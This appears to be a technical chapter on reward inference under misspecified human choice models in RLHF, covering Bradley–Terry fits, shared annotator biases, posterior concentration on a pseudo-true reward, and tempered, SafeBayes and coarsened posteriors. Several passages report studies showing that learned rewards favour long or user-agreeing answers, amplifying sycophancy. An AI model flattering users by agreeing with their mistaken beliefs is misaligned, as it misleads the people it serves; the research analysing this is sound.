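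**Agreement between kinds of feedback.** If a person's comparisons, ratings and corrections all reflect one reward function, the rewards inferred from each should agree, but they often don't. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1971 in which people chose one option but rated the other higher. A mismatch shows that at least one choice model is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a liking for long answers could favor them in both ratings and comparisons. Someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also pass this test, as well as any test that repeats questions.

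**Expert audit of a sample.** Specialists with more time and access to sources judge some of the same pairs, and the designer looks for a pattern in their disagreements with the annotators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, notes that annotators may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. Specialists are better placed to notice such errors. An audit can find a surface bias that every earlier check missed, if the experts don't share it. Small biases take a lot of expert time to find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines how annotators' condition affects their judgement, gives the example of a bias that raises the probability of choosing one response from 50% to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% significance level, a designer would need about 2,200 pairs that experts consider equally good.

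### A bias that fits perfectly

Let b(y) be the extra pull of an answer's surface features, measured in the same units as reward. In the length model from the previous section, this was the bias parameter times the answer's length. People then choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,(r_{\theta^*}(y_1) + b(y_1)) - (r_{\theta^*}(y_2) + b(y_2))\,]\big)$$

This is a Bradley–Terry model with reward function r_θ* + b. Xing shows, in a corollary to the loop result, that a reward model flexible enough to represent that sum will fit every choice probability exactly, so the fit will not reveal the error.

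For example, suppose a short answer is worth 1 point more than a long one, but length adds 2 points to the long answer's pull on choices. People then choose the long answer 73% of the time, and the fitted reward rates it 1 point higher. Held-out comparisons show the same 73%. The log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, because the pull of length, b, cancels just as reward does. More clicks only raise the probability the system assigns to people preferring the long answer.

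Only a regular bias would be this hard to detect. If length swayed people only when two answers were close in quality, the loops would stop cancelling. If it swayed some annotators and not others, repeated comparisons could reveal the difference. A reward model too simple to represent length would predict poorly. So the checks are best at catching irregular errors, and they miss biases that everyone shares and that affect every comparison in the same way.

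We have good reason to expect biases close to that description. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length sways human judgements, and that agreeing with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a shared bias towards agreeable answers carries over into the learned reward. Still, a correlation between length and approval doesn't prove bias, since longer answers often contain more of what people want. We can't tell from the comparisons alone how much of the effect is b and how much is θ*.

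### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π in every situation still has to find a pair (R, p) with p(R) = π. Every reward function has a planner that works, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

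Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out three absurd ones, which are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In the second, they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. In the third, they want the opposite and fail every time. Each is little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account people would recognise as sensible is longer, because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are.

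That last step is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the explanations. The sign problem is harder to avoid. For any planner p and reward R, you get the same behaviour by pairing −R with a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then acts as p would, and this pair is about equally simple. Boltzmann rationality has the same symmetry, because changing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. Designers rule out negative β because they assume that people are trying to get what they want, which is very reasonable but doesn't come from the data.

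Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, and several of the checks already rely on one. Calibration assumes that annotators pursue the reward in their instructions, and an audit assumes that experts are closer to the truth. Steinhardt and Evans discuss another assumption, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have had time to think, take advice or try out the options. Their example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in almost any situation, so more observations won't overturn it. People who doubt the theory draw on what they know about addiction.

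Knowing how someone reaches a decision can also help distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same choice. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think his hand is better because he seems confident. She would make the same call under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites. Someone who could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob could tell which was hers, but only if they knew what each step in her reasoning meant. Data on human attention provides crude evidence of how people decide. In the perceptual comparisons, Xing found that where people looked affected their choices independently of the true difference between the options, and that response times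 carried information about the size of that difference that the choices did not.

For length, the designer could supply the missing assumption by ruling that padding has no value. The designer can then take an answer, write a longer version with the same content, and ask people to choose between them. If they pick the longer version 73% of the time, length adds about 1 point of apparent reward at β = 1, which the designer can subtract. Anyone who thinks the extra words make an answer friendlier or easier to follow will object that this subtracts part of θ*.

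## What a wrong choice model does to the posterior

A designer may know that people favour long answers but not how much to correct for it, or may not know about the bias at all. If the system updates on the choices anyway, Bayes' rule produces a posterior that narrows with more choices, but whether it also gets closer to θ* depends on the choice model.

### Where the posterior ends up

Take two candidate reward functions, θ₁ and θ₂. Each choice dᵢ multiplies the odds between them by a likelihood ratio, so on a log scale it adds a term:

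$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)} = \log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p(d_i \mid \theta_1)}{p(d_i \mid \theta_2)}$$

As choices accumulate, the average of these terms settles at its expected value under g, the probabilities with which the person really chooses. That value is a difference between two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{d} g(d) \log\frac{g(d)}{p(d \mid \theta)}$$

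measures how badly the choice model predicts the person's choices when it uses reward function θ. It is zero only if the predictions match those choices exactly. For large n, the log-odds are therefore roughly

$$\log\frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta_2}) - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta_1})\big]$$

They grow in proportion to n in favour of whichever candidate predicts better, so the odds themselves grow exponentially. If the choice model is correct, θ* has a divergence of zero and no other candidate can overtake it. If the model is wrong, θ* has no such advantage, and the posterior concentrates on the *pseudo-true reward*

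$$\theta^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The skimmer from the South African example values brevity but clicks the more thorough-looking answer 95% of the time. That is closer to the 88% that the Boltzmann model predicts under informativeness than to the 27% under brevity, so each comparison adds an average of 1.04 to the log-odds of informativeness. Starting from even odds, ten comparisons typically bring the odds to about 30,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward function. A designer who knew about the skimming would have used 95% instead of 27%, and the odds would have moved towards brevity, but only to about 17 to 1 after a hundred comparisons, because 95% is so close to 88%. The odds move much faster under the wrong model because the clicks count as far stronger evidence than they are.

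The two candidates tie if the person clicks the longer answer about 60% of the time. At 58%, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability on brevity, and at 63%, on informativeness.

Jewson credits the general result to several papers, beginning with one by Berk in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended it to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates. The law of large numbers is enough to prove the result for two candidates, but a proof for infinitely many must also show that the worse candidates don't together keep a large share of the probability. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual assumption, that the prior puts some probability near the best candidate, isn't enough.

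The posterior may not settle on the best single candidate if a mixture of two of the model's distributions can fall outside the model. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, describes simulations of this case in which the posterior settled on the best mixture instead. Bradley–Terry has this property, as the earlier example of a mixed group of annotators showed. The simple result should still be a good guide for a reward with a few weights and plenty of data, but it is less certain for a large neural network.

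### The condition for comparisons

For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to question x, let P be the share of people who really prefer y₁, and let Δ_θ = r_θ(x, y₁) − r_θ(x, y₂). The pseudo-true reward minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-P \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta) - (1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the pairs that the designer shows to annotators. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* splits this quantity into two parts. One is the randomness of the clicks, which no reward function can remove, and the other is the average divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

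$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\big(P - \sigma(\beta \Delta_{\theta^{\dagger}})\big)\, \nabla_\theta \Delta_{\theta^{\dagger}}\big] = 0$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇Δ is the difference in features between the two answers, so the prediction errors have to cancel for every feature. If longer answers win more often than the model predicts, the fit therefore raises the weight on length until the errors for length cancel. Removing length from the features may not help, since the fit can then raise the weight on something correlated with length, such as the number of caveats.

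With a correct choice model, every prediction error is zero at θ*, so the condition holds whichever pairs the designer shows. If the model can't match the choices, some errors remain, and the reward at which they balance depends on how often each pair appears. In the earlier example of limited attention, the fit ranks B first when each comparison appears equally often, but ranks A first when the designer never compares B with C. The pseudo-true reward changes even though the annotators' values and habits stay the same.

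### A wrong centre and a wrong width

With enough data, and under regularity conditions, the posterior is close to a bell curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this remains true when the model is wrong. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the main conditions for independent data, which include a smooth likelihood and data that pin down every parameter. The curve is centred on the best-fitting estimate, which itself approaches θ†, and has variance

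$$\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}$$

where H is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at θ†. This is how uncertain a person should be if they believe the model. If the designer instead collected many fresh datasets of the same size and fitted each one, the estimates would scatter around θ† with variance

$$\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

where J is the variance of the log-likelihood's gradient from one observation to the next. Statisticians call this the *sandwich variance*, because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. For a correct model J equals H, and the two formulas agree. For a wrong model they generally don't, and so, as Kleijn and van der Vaart conclude, an interval with 95% posterior probability need not cover even θ† in 95% of datasets.

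Suppose 100 annotators each judge ten similar pairs of answers and choose the longer one 73% of the time overall. If the model treats the 1,000 judgments as independent, the reward gap has a posterior standard deviation of 0.07 at β = 1. But if each annotator gives the same verdict ten times, the data contain only 100 separate opinions. The estimate is still centred on the same value, but it varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.23, about three times the posterior standard deviation.

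The shared liking for length from the previous section has the opposite effect. In that example, the short answer was worth 1 point more, but people chose the long one 73% of the time. If the clicks are independent, Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly, so J equals H. With a flat prior and exactly 73% of clicks going to the long answer, the posterior for the long answer's reward advantage changes as follows:

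| Number of clicks | 95% posterior interval | True advantage | Distance of the truth from the centre, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 to 1.88 | −1 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 | −1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 to 1.14 | −1 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | −1 | 89 |

These intervals have the correct width for θ†. At 1,000 clicks, the long answer still leads by an average of 0.85 over the worst 5% of the posterior, so a CVaR rule comparing the two answers would choose the same one as the expected-value rule.

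Different errors in the choice model affect the posterior's centre and width differently. In the table below, "centre" means what the reward function favours, apart from its scale.

| Error | Effect on the centre | Effect on the width |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong β for everyone | None, if the rewards are free to rescale | Rescales with the rewards |
| Repeated verdicts from one person counted as independent | None | Too narrow |
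| Liking for length that everyone shares, with a flexible reward model | Shifts by the size of the bias | Correct, but around the wrong centre |
| Noise that varies between pairs | Usually shifts | Too narrow or too wide |
| Annotators with different values | Moves to a compromise | Usually too narrow if each person judges several pairs |
| Intransitive choices | Depends on which pairs people see | Too narrow or too wide |
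| Short-sightedness, false beliefs or a wrong list of options | Shifts, sometimes a long way | Usually wrong, unless another reward function happens to reproduce the choices |

Correcting the posterior's width, which the next section covers, would be enough for the case in the second row, but it can't move the misplaced centre in the third.

### How far the centre can move

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that a slightly wrong choice model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. They found one result against it and one in its favour. They studied maximum likelihood, which returns the single best-fitting reward function θ̃ and no posterior. With plenty of data and a prior that excludes nothing relevant, θ̃ and the centre of the posterior both approach θ†, so their results apply to the posterior's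 centre but not to its width.

Their negative result concerns people demonstrating a task with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push a lever. Fix any dataset and any assumed choice model. Hong and colleagues prove that some true choice model stays within any chosen divergence ε of the assumed one, for every situation and every reward function, and yet

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^{*}\|^{2} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sup_{\theta, \theta'} \|\theta - \theta'\|^{2}$$

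so that the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidates. (The constant is too generous. If θ̃ lies in the middle of an interval, no candidate is further away than half its length, and the square of a half is a quarter. The construction still produces a very large error.)

The proof starts with a tiny interval around each action in the dataset and a θ* far from θ̃. It assumes that people with reward function θ*, and nobody else, are unusually likely to act inside those intervals. The intervals can be so narrow that this hardly changes the overall probabilities, so the divergence stays small. But all the data fall inside them, so anyone who knew the true choice model would infer θ*, while the designer infers θ̃. In one example, the person is a billion times as likely as the model assumes to choose an action within a minute range, but only if θ is almost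 0. After one action in that range, the designer infers θ is about 1.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, because the bias has to occur exactly where the data fall. The result also depends on the dataset being fixed in advance. New demonstrations from the same person would almost all land outside the intervals, and the estimate would move back towards θ*. So the theorem shows what can happen with one particular dataset, but it doesn't show that θ† is far from θ*.

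Their positive result requires the choice model to be *strongly log-concave*, which means that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount κ in every direction of θ. The expected squared error is then at most 2/κ times the divergence between real and assumed behaviour at θ*. The last step of their proof is faulty, because it treats an average over choices made under θ* as though it were a divergence at θ̃. But the bound can be recovered for θ† in two steps, and only the assumed model has to be log-concave. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood under g. Since θ† minimises L and the curvature is at least κ,

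$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\theta^{\dagger} - \theta^{*}\|^{2} \;\le\; L(\theta^{*}) - L(\theta^{\dagger}) = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta^{*}}) - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta^{\dagger}}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta^{*}})$$

The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the bound on the error itself by only about 30%.

In the length example, the true gap was −1 and the fitted gap was 1, so the squared error is 4. At the true gap, the model predicts that 27% of people will choose the long answer, but 73% do, which gives a divergence of 0.46. The curvature between −1 and 1 is at least 0.197, so the bound is 4.7, not far above the actual error. The theorem holds here, but it guarantees little because the model was badly wrong. The designer also could not have calculated the bound, because the divergence has to be measured at θ*. The designer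 can see only the divergence at θ†, which is zero.

Log-concavity can also fail for sensible people. Roughly, it requires that if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Moving up is therefore evidence for both ends of the range and against the middle.

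For particular biases, they bound the divergence itself. False beliefs about what actions lead to can produce a divergence of at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

times the size of the error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that multiplier is 75,000. The bound shows that the divergence vanishes as the beliefs become accurate, but it's far too loose to use as an estimate.

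### What happened in the simulations

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than these bounds allow. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a riskier route past lava to a goal worth 3, and the system had to infer the value of the goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too readily. The error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never led to large errors. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the system had to infer the pad's position from players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

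They also recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before travelling far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of this imitated behaviour into a choice model of near-optimal play, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

This is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Each task had a single unknown number, which leaves far fewer ways to go wrong than a reward function with thousands of weights. The choice models also improved by more closely matching the behaviour that generated the data. A designer who corrects one bias and overlooks another may not see such steady improvement. Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward rather than in the resulting policy's performance, because some environments can turn a small reward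 error into a large loss.

### Why Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which errors in the choice model are harmless when people demonstrate a task and data are unlimited. If the model assumes Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β leaves the ranking of all policies intact, and no other error is guaranteed to. If the designer needs only the best policies to stay the best, the person's most likely action in every situation need only be the best one. A bias toward long answers violates this condition whenever it makes a worse answer the more popular choice.

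A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment can change even the best policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct values do not guarantee similar policies, contrary to what they expected in 2023. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the two rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the environment model, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

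The reason is that some very different reward functions produce identical behaviour. Suppose someone's discount factor is 0.99, and add to their reward 99 for entering a certain room, −1 for each step they stay there and −100 for leaving. After discounting, these additions cancel out, so the person behaves as before. At a discount factor of 0.98, the additions that cancel out are 98, −2 and −100, so the original ones amount to a bonus of 1 for every step that ends in the room. Larger additions make a larger bonus, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can hide a very large difference in what the reward function favours.

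Errors about the environment work in a similar way. If an action is equally likely to lead left or right, and the reward is 1,000 on the left and −1,000 on the right, the average reward is zero. If the true probabilities are 51% for left and 49% for right, the average is 20.

Their third result is about small changes in behaviour. Someone who gains 0.02 points by choosing A over B chooses A 50.5% of the time at β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. Mistaking one person for the other reverses the ranking, which Skalse and Abate's measure counts as the largest possible error. They prove that this problem affects every choice model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality. But if the scale of the reward is right, the person loses only 0.02 points per choice. How serious this is depends on whether the designer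 cares about the order of policies or the amount of reward lost.

These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues. Log-concavity requires every change in θ to have a noticeable effect on behaviour. The payments for entering and leaving the room have no effect, so κ is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data identify a unique reward function and treated ambiguity as a separate issue, whereas Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor and the environment depend on that ambiguity. The two groups also measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate object to using straight-line distance between reward functions because doubling every reward can count as a large error although the ranking stays the same, while reversing a ranking counts as a small error if the rewards are tiny.

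Skalse and Abate's guarantees also have to hold for every possible reward function, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough to break them. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such pairs in advance might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward function isn't excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the practical question as how much misspecification designers have to remove before the inferred rewards become accurate. The answer depends heavily on which reward functions the designers are prepared to rule out.

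Neither group studied what happens to a full posterior. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work on Bayesian inference that is similarly divided. One paper shows that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and another proves stability under a different measure of similarity. The logic of the update suggests that where choices don't distinguish between reward functions, the posterior keeps the spread of the prior, so a cautious rule still has alternatives to guard against. Where choices do distinguish between them, the posterior narrows around θ†, whether or not θ† is correct. Even a wide posterior doesn't help in the room example, because a system that plans with the same wrong discount factor ranks policies identically with or without the extra payments. Considering the worst of these reward functions therefore doesn't change its choice.

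### Which way the centre moves

A designer who can't tell how far the posterior's centre has moved might still hope to know the direction. To examine this, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses three openly available reward models to score two sets of generated answers to the same questions, one agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and the other correcting it. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The two sets came from different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect style.

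The paper measures the tilt in people's preferences as the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. If Bradley–Terry can reproduce the choices exactly, the tilt equals the difference in average reward between the two groups of answers. If it can't, the tilt and the reward difference may have opposite signs. The paper shows this with a constructed example of four answers, in which A and B agree with the user and C and D correct the user. In the data, A makes up 10% of answers, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%. The preferences contain a loop, which the best-fitting reward function can't reproduce.

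| Comparison | Real share preferring the first answer | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| B over D | 98% | 58% |
| D over C | 94% | 40% |
| C over B | 64% | 53% |

The tilt is +0.316, in favour of agreement. But the best-fitting rewards are −0.274 for A, 0.024 for B, 0.145 for C and −0.281 for D, so the agreeing answers' average reward is 0.066 lower than that of the correcting ones.

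Most of the positive tilt comes from B's near-unanimous wins over D, since a 98% share has log-odds of 3.9. Fitting so large a lead for B over D would worsen the model's predictions for more common comparisons, especially B against C. Under a simpler measure of preference, correcting answers would have come out ahead from the start, because agreeing answers win only 48% of their comparisons with them.

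The paper also proves that a large enough tilt settles the direction. The tilt must exceed the average prediction error divided by δ(1 − δ), where all the real and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. In this example it would have to exceed about 8.8, so the theorem does not settle the direction here.

The mismatch happens to favour correction here, but if the labels were swapped, the reward function would favour agreement even though the measured tilt favours correction. A designer could detect this error with a cycle test. The log-odds around the loop from B to D to C and back to B sum to 7.3 instead of zero, so the test would reject the model given enough data.

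## Weakening the update with tempered and generalized posteriors

A designer whose choice model fails its tests may have no better one. The designer can keep the model but give each click less weight in the update. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a loss ℓ(θ, d), which measures how badly the reward function θ accounts for a choice d. The default is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(d | θ).
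2. Choose the *learning rate* w, which sets how much the choices count relative to the prior.
3. Update the prior:

$$p_w(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, d_i)\Big)$$

4. Check how well the result predicts new clicks, and whether the chosen policy changes under other reasonable values of w.

The result is a *generalized posterior*. With the default loss, it becomes a *tempered posterior*, proportional to p(θ) p(D | θ)^w. Setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. At w = 0.5, two identical clicks count as one. In the South African example, the first click raises the probability of informativeness from 0.50 to 0.64 instead of 0.77, and a second click raises it to 0.77.

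### Where the formula comes from

An exponent on the likelihood looks like an arbitrary fix. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derived it by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision problem. Consider every possible distribution q over reward functions. A good q favours reward functions with a low loss but doesn't stray from the prior without reason. Adding the two costs gives

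$$F(q) = w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\ell(\theta, d_i)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Let Z be the constant that makes the generalized posterior sum to one. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_w) - \log Z$$

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p_w, so the generalized posterior is the unique minimizer.

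The second term has to be a KL divergence because Bissiri and colleagues require that updating on Monday's clicks and then on Tuesday's give the same posterior as updating on both days' clicks at once. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only KL has this property.

The derivation does not assume that the choice model is correct. But if the model is wrong, the update with the default loss concerns θ†, the pseudo-true reward, and the derivation gives no reason to think that θ† is close to θ*.

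It also leaves open the weight w on the loss. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change which reward function minimizes it, but it makes the posterior much narrower. A general loss has no natural scale, unlike a likelihood, whose probabilities must sum to one. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) adds that anyone who adopts a generalized posterior must be willing to bet at its odds, so the scale matters even if the loss is sensible.

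### Setting w

The obvious Bayesian approach is to give w a prior and learn it from the same data as θ. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this tends to choose a w close to 1 and doesn't improve predictions. They proposed an alternative, SafeBayes, and tested it on a regression problem they had designed to cause trouble.

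In the simplest version, a Bayesian model fitted 100 points with polynomials of degree up to 50. The true curve was a flat line at zero. A coin toss decided whether each point got a random position between −1 and 1 and a noisy height, or was placed at the origin, exactly on the true curve. The points at the origin had no noise, which violated the model's assumption that the noise is the same everywhere. Ordinary Bayes fitted a wiggly curve and predicted badly, although the flat line was the best candidate and had a substantial prior probability. Ordinary Bayes performed well without the points at the origin.

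The trouble comes from averaging. On a log scale, a mixture of many wiggly curves can predict the data better than any single curve in the model, so curves that are individually bad keep their weight. SafeBayes scores each value of w in a way that removes this advantage. It goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and measures how well a single random draw from it predicts the next point. The chosen w minimizes the total loss:

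$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_w(\theta \mid d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(d_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

The usual Bayesian score averages the predictions and then takes the logarithm. A score that takes the logarithm before averaging penalizes bad individual curves even when their average is good.

SafeBayes chose a w of about 0.4 for the polynomials, and its predictions were close to the truth. In larger experiments, only four of 50 or 100 input variables mattered. Ordinary Bayes did badly, and worse with 100 variables than with 50. SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points as it did under a correct model, which is reasonable when half of them carry little information. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open whether real datasets cause the same problem. In their experiments the best-fitting candidate, θ†, was also the right answer, so SafeBayes only had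 to bring the posterior to it. If a designer's clicks are biased, θ† itself is wrong, and SafeBayes would not correct it.

Another approach matches the width of the posterior to the scatter of the estimates across fresh datasets. For a single reward weight, the tempered posterior has variance 1/(wnH) and the sandwich variance is J/(nH²), so they agree when

$$w = \frac{H}{J}$$

In the earlier example, 100 annotators each gave the same verdict ten times. J is ten times H, so w should be 0.1, which widens the posterior standard deviation from 0.07 to the correct 0.23. With several reward weights, each may need a different correction, and Jewson notes that a single w generally can't provide them all. Other methods change the shape of the log-likelihood so that the posterior has the right width in every direction.

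With coverage methods, the designer pursues the same aim by trial and error. The designer resamples the data many times, checks how often the 95% interval contains the original estimate, and adjusts w until it does so 95% of the time. In the repeated-verdict example, the designer has to resample annotators instead of individual clicks, because resampling clicks would treat the repeated verdicts as independent.

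Cross-validation chooses the w that best predicts held-out data, so its choice depends on how predictions are scored. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression whose model left out one of the three relevant inputs. The chosen w shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n when they scored the full predictive distribution, but settled near a constant, as it did under SafeBayes, when they scored only the squared error of the posterior mean.

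In *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) separate prediction from estimation, two aims that can be confused in cross-validation. They score the held-out points one at a time for prediction, and score the joint probability of the whole held-out set for estimation. The joint score favours a posterior with plenty of probability near θ†. They put a prior on w and update it with the held-out data, so the designer also learns how uncertain w is.

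| Method | Chooses the w that | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Gives the best predictions from single draws | Refits the posterior at every data point for every w |
| Variance matching | Makes the posterior as wide as the scatter of estimates | One w can't suit every reward weight |
| Coverage | Makes 95% intervals contain θ† 95% of the time | Requires many refits and the right unit of resampling |
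| Cross-validation | Best predicts held-out data | Many values of w may predict equally well |

A posterior predictive check can fail to identify a suitable w, though it seems to need little computation. The designer simulates data from the fitted model, compares their log-likelihood with that of the real data, and takes the smallest w at which the real data don't look unusually bad. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this fails for linear models with Gaussian noise and a standard uninformative prior. If the designer knows the noise variance, the check gives the same result for every w. If not, the result depends on w and the size of the dataset but not on the data themselves, so the choice of w is fixed before anyone collects data. In simulations the check chose the smallest w available, and its 90% prediction intervals contained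 97–99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection. Le's proof doesn't cover Bradley–Terry models, but a designer can test for the problem by running the check on different sets of simulated clicks and seeing whether the chosen w ever changes.

All of these methods depend on a mismatch between the model and the clicks. If everyone shares a liking for length and a flexible reward model fits the clicks exactly, there is no mismatch to show that the clicks should be trusted less. Variance matching and coverage methods therefore both leave w at 1. SafeBayes does not choose a much smaller w either, because it does so only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate.

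### Losses that can move the centre

Under the log-likelihood, a click's loss goes to infinity as its predicted probability approaches zero, so a few very surprising clicks can pull the whole fit towards them. Robust losses cap this penalty. One common family, which Lee and colleagues use, runs from log loss to squared error. If the model gave probability q to the click that occurred, the squared-error loss is (1 − q)², which never exceeds 1.

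Suppose the reward depends on one feature with a true weight of 1, and β = 1. In 95% of pairs, the answers differ by 1 unit, and people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts. In the other 5%, they differ by 5 units, but an interface fault makes the clicks random. With unlimited data, minimizing the log loss gives an estimated weight of 0.49, while minimizing the squared error gives 0.98. At a weight near 1, the predicted probabilities for the faulty pairs are already close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the weight barely affects their squared error, and the other pairs determine the estimate.

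This gain depends on the faulty clicks disagreeing with the rest. Both losses are *proper*: their expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the real click rate. If one reward function can match every click rate, as in the length example, it minimizes every proper loss. So switching between them leaves the fitted advantage of the long answer at +1, although the true advantage is −1.

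The loss can correct the length bias only if it contains some information about length. For example, the designer could ignore comparisons in which one answer is much longer than the other. The remaining clicks would provide little information about length, so the prior would largely determine length's weight.

### Coarsening

With a fixed w, enough clicks will overwhelm any prior that doesn't rule out their conclusion. The coarsened posterior limits how much the clicks can ever count. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that do follow the model. Conditioning on the exact observations would then be a mistake. Instead, they condition on the uncorrupted data lying within some KL distance R of the observed data. They don't know R, so they give it an exponential distribution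 with mean 1/m. After some approximation, the result is a tempered posterior with

$$w = \frac{m}{m+n}$$

The n data points then count as nm/(m + n) points, which is close to n when n is small and never reaches m. As n grows, the posterior approaches

$$p(\theta)\, \exp\big(-m\, \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_\theta)\big)$$

and keeps this width forever.

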